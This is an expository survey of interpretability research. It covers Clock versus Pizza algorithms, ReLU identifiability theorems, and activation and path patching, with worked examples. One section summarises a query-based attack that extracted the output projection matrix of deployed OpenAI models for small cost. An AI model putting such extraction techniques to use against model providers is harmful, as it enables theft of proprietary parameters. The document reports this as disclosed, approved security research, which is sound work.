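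*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known candidate for such a difference. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to zero after 58, much as the hours on a clock start over after 12. The networks learned to place each number on a circle, at an angle equal to the number times a fixed frequency. The paper describes two ways to compute the answer from these positions.

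The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30° after a full turn. That is the position of 1, and three hours after ten o'clock is indeed one o'clock. Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply coordinates, as in

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

The attention mechanism can supply this multiplication.

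The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. The network can do this with sums and absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The method works badly when the numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and has no clear direction. The network Zhong and colleagues studied made up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, with three it got 91.4%, and with all of them it got 100%.

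Both algorithms can give perfect answers, but their logits differ. For a circle with frequency $w$, the logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza's logits smaller when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 if the correct answer's logit depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, and 1 if it doesn't depend on that difference at all. The network they classed as a Pizza scored 0.17, and the one they classed as a Clock scored 0.85. Someone who can't tell the two networks apart from their answers can therefore do so from their logits, without looking inside either network.

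The network's design affected which pattern appeared. When the researchers gradually replaced learned attention with constant attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Clock pattern to the Pizza pattern. Wider networks switched while more of the learned attention remained.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that these are versions of one general method rather than two algorithms. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The paper compares the method to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which programmers can write with different data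 structures without changing the algorithm.

A partly overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped neurons that respond to the same frequency and examined their inputs together. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does. A true Clock would place them on a circle, with one point for each sum. They found the same disc in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, with both learned and constant attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

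This is strong evidence against Zhong and colleagues' interpretation, since it comes partly from their own networks. The difference in logits they measured still needs an explanation, but it may reflect two variants of one procedure. Clock and Pizza still show that different algorithms can give the same answers, but they are no longer a convincing example of training producing two different algorithms.

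There is better evidence that one algorithm can move between parts of a network. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. For indirect-object identification, they found that some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name or lowers the repeated name's score. In Pythia-160m, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable because other heads took over.

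Tigges and colleagues then found that each step's contribution stayed fairly steady during training, while individual heads gained and lost their roles. Most of the procedure also appeared in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

The changes that He and colleagues found in Pythia-160m may therefore mostly concern which heads perform the computation. Their patches test whether a set of heads carries the answer but don't separate the steps that produced it, so all ten training runs could follow much the same procedure. Even then, a claim about specific neurons or heads would have to differ from run to run.

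## Could enough queries reveal a network's internal structure?

Networks A and B compute the same function because A has an idle neuron and B has two copies of one neuron. Many networks have no idle or duplicate neurons. For some of these, the complete record of inputs and outputs determines every weight, apart from a few changes that make no practical difference, so unlimited queries would in principle be enough to work out the whole network. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network, so it is false that behaviour can never reveal internals.

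### Two harmless changes

The function $\max(0, z)$ that A and B use is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Here is another ReLU network, with one input and two neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x - 2) + 5\max(0,\, x)$$

When $x$ is 3, the two activations are 4 and 3, and the output is $12 + 15 = 27$.

Reordering the neurons, for example, doesn't change the sum of their contributions as long as each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

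The other is to rescale a neuron. For any $c > 0$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant term by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. With $c = 10$, the first neuron's term becomes $0.3\max(0,\, 20x - 20)$. Its activation at $x = 3$ is now 40 instead of 4, but it still adds 12 to the output.

These changes barely affect claims about which neurons matter. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output from 27 to 15 in both versions. Copying in its activation from another input has the same effect in both, because the copied value is also ten times as large in the rescaled version. Only setting the neuron to a fixed nonzero value gives different results. Setting it to 1, for example, makes the output 18 in the original and 15.3 in the rescaled version. The example also shows that the size of a ReLU neuron's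 activation is a poor guide to its importance.

### When the function fixes the weights

A network's weights are identifiable if every network of the same design that computes the same function differs from it only in the order and scaling of its neurons.

The graph of $f$ shows how this is possible. It is flat below 0, has a slope of 5 between 0 and 1, and has a slope of 11 above 1. The two kinks show where the neurons switch on. At the second kink the slope rises by 6, which is the first neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight. The graph doesn't show whether that 6 is $2 \times 3$ or $20 \times 0.3$, but these differ only by rescaling.

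In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off where the input crosses a straight line, and the output has a crease along that line. A second-layer neuron's crease bends where it crosses one of those lines, because the signal it receives changes slope. An observer can therefore use the pattern of creases to tell which neurons are in the first layer.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, used this geometry to prove that every ReLU network design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer has some identifiable weight settings. These include a whole region of settings, so small changes to the weights don't destroy the property. The theorem rules out every rival network of the same design, while earlier theorems ruled out only rivals that met certain technical conditions.

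The "most" in the title refers to designs, not trained networks. The theorem shows that each design has an identifiable region but does not estimate its size, which Grillo and Montúfar list as an open problem.

For one family of networks, there is an estimate. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks with two hidden layers, the first of which is no wider than the input. They set aside exceptional weight settings that depend on exact coincidences, which a random choice would almost never produce. For all the others, they found that the weights fail to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

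- A second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative constant term, so it never switches on.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive ones, so it never switches off.
- Every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and negative weights and a negative constant term otherwise.

These conditions depend only on signs, so Gegenfurtner and colleagues could bound the share of weight settings that are identifiable. By their formula, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5% with ten neurons in each hidden layer, and at most 26% with two neurons in the first layer and ten in the second. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so neither figure is an estimate for trained networks. The family also excludes the usual language model MLP, whose hidden layer is wider than its input, as in pythia-1b.

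### Networks that stay ambiguous

A network is identifiable only if it needs every neuron to compute its function. If you could remove a neuron and preserve the function by adjusting the other weights, many different weight settings would compute that function. The theorems therefore exclude A, B and every other network with idle or duplicated neurons.

Even a network with no redundant neurons can be unidentifiable. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this happens across a whole region of weight settings for designs with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer.

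Their construction uses two ReLU neurons that never switch off. A ReLU neuron that is always on is a linear function of its inputs, so one can mix the two neurons without changing the network's outputs, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied. Ablating one of the neurons after mixing removes a different signal than ablating it before.

The third case on the list of Gegenfurtner and colleagues is less obvious. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes

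$$\max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2) - 1\big)$$

Now add 1 inside the first inner neuron and subtract 1 more outside it:

$$\max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 + 1) - \max(0, x_2) - 2\big)$$

The two expressions are equal for every input. But when $x_1$ is −0.5, the first inner neuron is off in the original and has an activation of 0.5 in the altered version. The second-layer neuron stays off until $x_1$ is above 1, so its output doesn't change when the earlier neuron switches on. If this is true of every second-layer neuron, no query can reveal whether the earlier neuron was active on such an input.

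Checking a network a few layers at a time can't establish that the whole network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that, in some networks with three hidden layers, the first two layers are identifiable together and so are the last two, but all three together are not. For some exceptional weight settings, even a neuron's layer is ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give an example of three networks that compute the same function, which has three creases. Each network produces a different one of these creases in its first layer and the other two in its second.

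A broader approach is to look for a complete set of symmetries, a list of changes that accounts for every pair of networks with the same function. For networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, changes within single layers are enough, and they all follow from the identity $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) proves that single-layer changes are not enough for ReLU networks, because some symmetries span three or more layers, and it identifies the further symmetries needed to complete the list. A researcher who knew all the symmetries could describe every network that might have produced the observed function, but could not tell which one did.

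### The final layer of two matching models

Language models are transformers, and the theorems above don't cover attention. One result applies directly to language models, but only to the last step of the computation.

Let $h(x)$ be the final vector that a model computes for prompt $x$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns this vector into logits. Suppose a second model, with final vector $h'(x)$ and matrix $W'$, gives the same logits for every prompt:

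$$W' h'(x) = W h(x)$$

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that there is then a single invertible matrix $M$ for which

$$h'(x) = M h(x) \qquad W' = W M^{-1}$$

If the models also add a constant to each logit, the relation can be affine, meaning that it can include a constant shift, $h'(x) = M h(x) + b$. The proof works because the logits determine either model's final vector, so each vector must be a linear function of the other.

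The theorem assumes that both models' final vectors have the same length, that neither matrix ignores any direction in them, and that the vectors vary in every direction across the prompts. These conditions can fail in practice. GPT-2 small has final vectors with 768 numbers, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that only 757 dimensions had a measurable effect on the model's logits, so the logits can't determine what happens in the other 11.

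Two separately trained models also never match exactly. Lee and Kondor have a version for approximate matches. If the logits differ by a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, then a linear map takes one model's final vectors to the other's with a mean squared error of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how strongly $W'$ responds to the direction it responds to least. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the error in the vectors can be 100 times the error in the logits, so close agreement in behaviour may still allow large differences in directions that the output nearly ignores.

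This limits how different two models can be inside. If a simple linear classifier can tell from one model's final vector whether the subject is singular or plural, an equivalent classifier can do the same with the other's. But the final vector is a sum, and the total doesn't reveal what each head and neuron contributed. One model could write the plural signal with a single neuron in layer 13 and the other with fifty neurons spread over several layers. Lee and Kondor note that the relation between earlier layers need not be affine.

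### What researchers have recovered from deployed models

Model extraction is the attempt to recover a model's parameters by querying it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between trying to match the original's accuracy on some task and trying to reproduce its output for every input. A copy that only matches accuracy is weak evidence about the original's components, since the ten versions of Pythia-160m had similar accuracy but relied on different numbers of attention heads.

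Researchers have had some success with the second goal on small ReLU networks, and have recovered some almost exactly. This fits the identifiability theorems. But according to Carlini and colleagues, those methods don't scale to deployed language models, which take in tokens rather than continuous numbers, use attention and other functions besides ReLU, are far larger, and report their outputs with limited precision.

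"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered part of several deployed models. For less than $20, it extracted the whole matrix that converts the final vector into logits in two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This showed that their final vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the attack recovered only the length of the vector, and the paper estimates that extracting the matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make such attacks harder.

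The recovered matrix is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model also used to test the method, the matrix has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. It contains about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model's parameters, and includes no attention heads or neurons.

Carlini and colleagues recovered even this matrix, $W$, only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix, which is the same freedom that Lee and Kondor's theorem allows. Carlini and colleagues also prove that exact recovery is impossible for transformers with a residual stream. The result still shows that ordinary queries can reveal some parameters of a large commercial model, but it doesn't help to find the neurons behind "are".

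### From theorems to prompts

The identifiability theorems compare networks that share a known design. Someone who doesn't know the number of layers and neurons can't use the theorems to rule out a wider network with duplicated neurons. Developers of open models publish these details, but anyone with an open model's parameters doesn't need to infer them from its behaviour.

The theorems also assume exact outputs for every point in a continuous space of inputs. A language model accepts only sequences of tokens, so a user can't observe how it would respond to a point halfway between the vectors for "parent" and "parents". Restricting the inputs in this way can hide differences that the theorems rely on. If the only possible inputs are 0 and 1, then $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x - 1)$ always agree, although they differ at 0.5 and become positive at different points.

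The number of queries matters too. Grillo and Montúfar show that for a ReLU network covered by their theorem, the number of independent quantities to determine is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 231 parameters and 20 hidden neurons, so it has 211 such quantities. Outputs for fewer than 211 inputs can't determine the weights throughout any region of settings. Outputs for 211 or more may not be enough either, and Grillo and Montúfar leave open when a finite set of inputs is enough. Their theorem doesn't cover language models, but comparing measurements with parameters still gives a sense of scale. A study that records one logit difference for each of 2,800 test pairs has 2,800 numbers, while pythia-1b has about a billion parameters.

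So a network's behaviour can determine its internals in some cases. But behavioural studies of language models can't use these theorems to find neurons or circuits, because the theorems require a different kind of network and a different kind of data.

A researcher who overcame all this and recovered an exact copy of a closed model would have every parameter, as Yao and colleagues did when they downloaded pythia-1b, but would not yet know which neurons affect the choice between "are" and "is". To find out, the researcher would still have to intervene on the copy.

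## How does activation patching test what a component does?

Researchers usually search a model's recorded activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. For subject-verb agreement, they would save the residual stream at one layer for thousands of prompts, label each prompt singular or plural, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe labels the remaining prompts correctly, that layer carries information about grammatical number.

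The model may still not use that information. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, call probing correlational for this reason. They add that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether language models choose a rhyme before they start writing the line that ends with it. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They then trained probes on the activations at the newline after "fright" to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. The probes did well in Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, which suggested that all three models had already picked a rhyme. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the newline, only Gemma's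 rhymes changed. In the other two models, attention may have copied information about "fright" to the newline without anything later depending on it.

Attention maps have a similar weakness. They show how much weight a head gives to each earlier token, but not whether the head's output affects the prediction. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables, compares two first-layer heads whose attention was equally concentrated. Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other did not.

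Attention can also be a result of the model's choice. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies multiple-choice prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". Some heads attend strongly to the letter B, but the letter also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose B. The paper therefore uses attention only to describe heads and relies on interventions for its causal claims.

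### Copying one activation into another run

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one important detail and lead to different answers. Researchers call one "clean" and the other "corrupted", although both can be perfectly good English. Here "The parents" is the clean prompt and "The parent" is the corrupted one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the two prompts, preferably with the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.
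2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved clean value and let the later layers recompute.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.

With the logit difference $\Delta$ between "are" and "is" as the measure, the normalised effect is

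$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching. The effect is then

$$\frac{2 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the logit difference to its clean value. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

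The effects of different components needn't add up to 1, so an effect of 0.8 doesn't mean that the component accounts for 80% of the prediction. For example, if a neuron detects the plural and a later head carries its signal to the verb position, patching either one might give 0.8.

A patch can also score well by disrupting the model's computation. If it made "are" and "is" equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect would be 0.4, even if the patch had carried over no information about the plural. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends checking the two logits separately, to see whether the right answer's logit rose or only the wrong answer's fell.

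The score is unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same output. If the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences is 0.1, a patch that moves the output by only 0.08 also scores 0.8. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, checked their results by leaving out comparisons with a gap below 0.1.

Their study shows what a typical search looks like. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment, a name or the code could be changed so that the description no longer matched what the program did. For example, a program might test for even numbers but have "odd" in its description. They copied the whole residual stream at one token and one layer from a model's run on one version to its run on the other, and repeated this across tokens and layers in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

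The effect was strongest at the changed words around layer 2 (median best score 1.01), at a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 and 11 (0.52), and at the last token around layers 23 to 26 (1.00). The high first and last scores are unsurprising, because copying the residual stream at a changed word in an early layer is almost the same as editing the word, and copying it at the last token in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle result is more informative because it identifies particular tokens that carry information from the changed words to the last token. In half of the comparisons there was at most one such token.

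These results show where the information is but not which head or neuron put it there. To find that out, researchers patch the outputs of individual components.

Even when patching a single attention head, a researcher can copy either its attention weights or its output. The output is $z = \alpha V$, where $\alpha$ holds the attention weights and $V$ holds the information available at each token. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), which studies transformers that reuse the same layers several times, gives an example with two lookup tasks. In the first run, the model looks up C and finds D. The second run's prompt lists B under A and E under C, and the model looks up A and finds B. Copying the head's attention weights from the first run into the second should make the model look under C and answer E, while copying the head's output should make it answer D. The two patches did select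 different answers in the experiments, so a head's attention pattern doesn't determine what the head passes on.

### What the choice of prompts can reveal

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A neuron that detects the need for a verb would have about the same activation after "The parent" and "The parents", so copying that activation across would change little, however important the neuron is.

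Researchers can study one part of a computation by choosing which prompt to patch activations from. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Using the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that deal with the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds components that select which fact to recall.

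A component's measured effect therefore depends on the pair of prompts used, and testing many pairs of the same kind doesn't remove this limit. If every test swaps one landmark for another, the results provide little evidence about how the model comes to name a city at all.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying a corrupted activation into a clean run is called noising. The two methods can give completely different results.

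A component might act as an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, or as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are. In both examples, the clean inputs are (1,1) and the corrupted inputs are (0,0).

| Gate | Clean output | Corrupted output | Noise one input | Denoise one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1, no change | 1, restored |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0, broken | 0, no change |

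Noising one input of the OR gate changes nothing because the other input is still 1. A researcher who only noised one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters, although noising both would switch the gate off. Denoising has the opposite weakness, since it reveals both inputs of the OR gate but neither input of the AND gate.

Language models can contain both arrangements. Two heads that write the same information work like an OR gate, and a neuron that needs signals from two earlier heads works like an AND gate. Some heads take over only when another head fails, which makes the failed head look less important under noising.

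If noising a component breaks the behaviour, the behaviour needed that component when everything else was clean. If denoising a component restores the behaviour, its clean activation was sufficient even though everything else was corrupted. A component can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A component can be sufficient to restore the answer when patched and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The neuron needed the head to reach its clean activation, but the patch supplies that activation directly, so the head doesn't have to copy the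 information again.

Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, which all the relevant information passes through. Running both tests can therefore show more than either alone. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran both tests with their Python programs and found the same sequence of early, middle and late sites with each.

### From gender bias to facts

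Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug for some disease also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug affects the disease indirectly through the aspirin and directly through everything else. Vig and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2020, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps, like the aspirin. Mueller and colleagues credit that work with making causal methods popular in a field that had relied heavily on probes.

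Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 and several other models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" was the proportional increase in this ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

In the experiment, a neuron's indirect effect was the change in the model's output when the word stayed "nurse" but the neuron was given the activation it had for "man". The direct effect was the change when the word became "man" but the neuron was held at its activation for "nurse".

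One experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming" before and after patching in attention weights from the same sentence with "he". In GPT-2 small, patching ten well-chosen heads had as large an effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a small group chosen to increase it can match the total without including every head that matters.

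The neurons with the strongest effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. This is weaker evidence of a special mechanism, because the researchers patched neurons at the position of the profession, and changing a word's representation that early is close to changing the word itself.

Two years later, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method, called causal tracing, to look for facts inside a model, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The researchers first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a normal prompt. They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. Finally, they restored individual internal states from the first run to see which ones made it answer correctly again.

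Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether lower layers affect the prediction through the MLPs. They restored a lower layer while holding later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. The lowest layers then lost most of their effect, which suggests that their influence passes through the MLPs. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not cause a comparable loss. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt.

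They supported this by editing one MLP layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. The success of such edits is weaker support than it first appears, because the places that patching identifies are not always the best places to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points this out in a later study of a different kind of language model. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B to choose which layers to edit.

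### How corruption and measurement change the result

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, but replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" would also remove the information that points to Paris. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether the choice between these methods matters.

They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used random noise, much as Meng and colleagues had reported, but the peak was barely noticeable when they used replacement words. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement words.

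Experiments on indirect-object identification suggest a reason. On ordinary prompts, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers swapped one name for another, the heads did the same with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

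Zhang and Nanda then restored the signals from the earlier heads that direct this attention. The normalised effect was 1.04, a full recovery, with swapped names, but only 0.49 with noise. Noise seems to disturb the heads in ways that go beyond removing the name, perhaps because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise doesn't always exaggerate, since replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. Still, a swapped prompt is easier to interpret because the model processes it normally.

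The results also depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. Almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

Zhang and Nanda also compared logit differences with probabilities as measures of a patch's effect. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the correct name, and the logit difference detected both. Probability missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11, because the correct name already had an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a head that lowers the correct name's score meant −0.027 or below. This head scored −0.022.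 With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and probability missed both heads.

Equal changes in logits can also produce different changes in probability. If a head adds 2 to one token's logit, it can raise that token's probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 50% to about 88%. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases.

Patching several layers at once can also mislead. Using Meng and colleagues' noise and probability measure, Zhang and Nanda found that patching three, five or ten MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may have an effect together that none has alone, like the inputs to an AND gate. A peak around layer 16 in such an experiment is therefore evidence about a group of layers rather than layer 16 itself.

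Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible and measuring logit differences. Heimersheim and Nanda also favour logit differences but suggest computing several measures, because a result that appears in all of them is stronger evidence.

### Patching one connection

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for everything that comes after it, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through a later head. Path patching solves this by changing only what one component receives from another.

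A two-layer network with a residual stream shows the difference:

$$h = x + f_0(x) \qquad y = h + f_1(h)$$

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(h) = \max(0, h - 1)$. The clean input is 1, which gives $h = 3$ and $y = 5$. The corrupted input is 0, which makes $f_0$ output 0 instead of 2.

| Where $f_0$'s output changes from 2 to 0 | Final output $y$ |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 |
| Everywhere | 1 |
| Only where it feeds $f_1$ | 3 |
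| Only where it feeds the output directly | 3 |

Ordinary patching shows that $f_0$ accounts for 4 of the 5 units. Path patching shows that 2 of these reach the output through $f_1$ and the other 2 reach it directly.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to study indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Working backwards from the answer, they replaced each attention head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only along paths that bypassed other heads. Three heads strongly supported the correct name, and two opposed it.

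Wang and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that influence these three. An attention head computes its weights by comparing its query, a vector at the current token, with vectors at earlier tokens. The researchers patched only the direct connections from earlier heads to the three heads' queries, counting a connection as direct even if it passed through MLPs. Four earlier heads mattered most, and their signals kept the later heads from attending to the repeated name.

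Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For the two-layer example, this gives

$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, gives those the clean input, and gives all the others the corrupted one. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same. The score is

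$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with the listed paths kept clean}}{\text{average change with no paths kept clean}}$$

They used this to test an explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. After "I missed you so bad I missed you so", an induction head helps predict "bad". According to the standard explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed "so" last time. In a small two-layer model, the paths in this explanation scored only 28.2%, where 0% means doing no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%. The standard explanation therefore described only part of what these heads did.

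Some experiments called path patching measure indirect effects as well as direct ones. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets the components between two heads respond to the change, so its scores include effects that pass through those components.

Tests of the paths between components also need controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of eight heads with their outputs on the same question without the misleading suggestion. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the suggestions had changed, while replacing random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. This is strong evidence that the eight heads matter, but the evidence about how they are connected is weaker. In Gemma-2-2b, the only model in which they tested the path, the heads that affect the answer passed on signals from the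 heads that attend to the suggested letter, but they also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers.

Patching random heads as a control doesn't rule out every other explanation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a second control, in which the heads being tested receive activations from a prompt with the same rule but different words. If the patch still works, those heads must carry information that doesn't depend on the particular words.

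### Five heads that carry a rhyme

Ma and Rui used ordinary patching and path patching to test what the rhyme information at the newline did. They ran the models on pairs of opening lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the models then wrote a second line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear".

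This is noising, but it tests whether the patch produces the other rhyme as well as whether it breaks the original one. A damaged model would be unlikely to produce the other rhyme by accident. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the rhyme word with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, the other rhyme almost never appeared.

Patching the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B's early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same layer and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the lines took the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked in every layer, and patching the newline had almost no effect. These models seem to go back to the word "fright" when they produce the rhyme.

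Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that move the information to the newline in Gemma. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the newline to the rhyme word and patched the top ones together. Patching the top two or three did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Attention was a good way to choose candidates here, but patching was needed to show that those heads affected the rhyme.

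They used path patching in two stages to isolate the route from the rhyme word. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the residual stream at the rhyme word replaced, and saved the five heads' outputs at the newline. They then ran the unaltered "fright" prompt and inserted only those five outputs. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at the newline. Patching random heads or MLP outputs had no effect.

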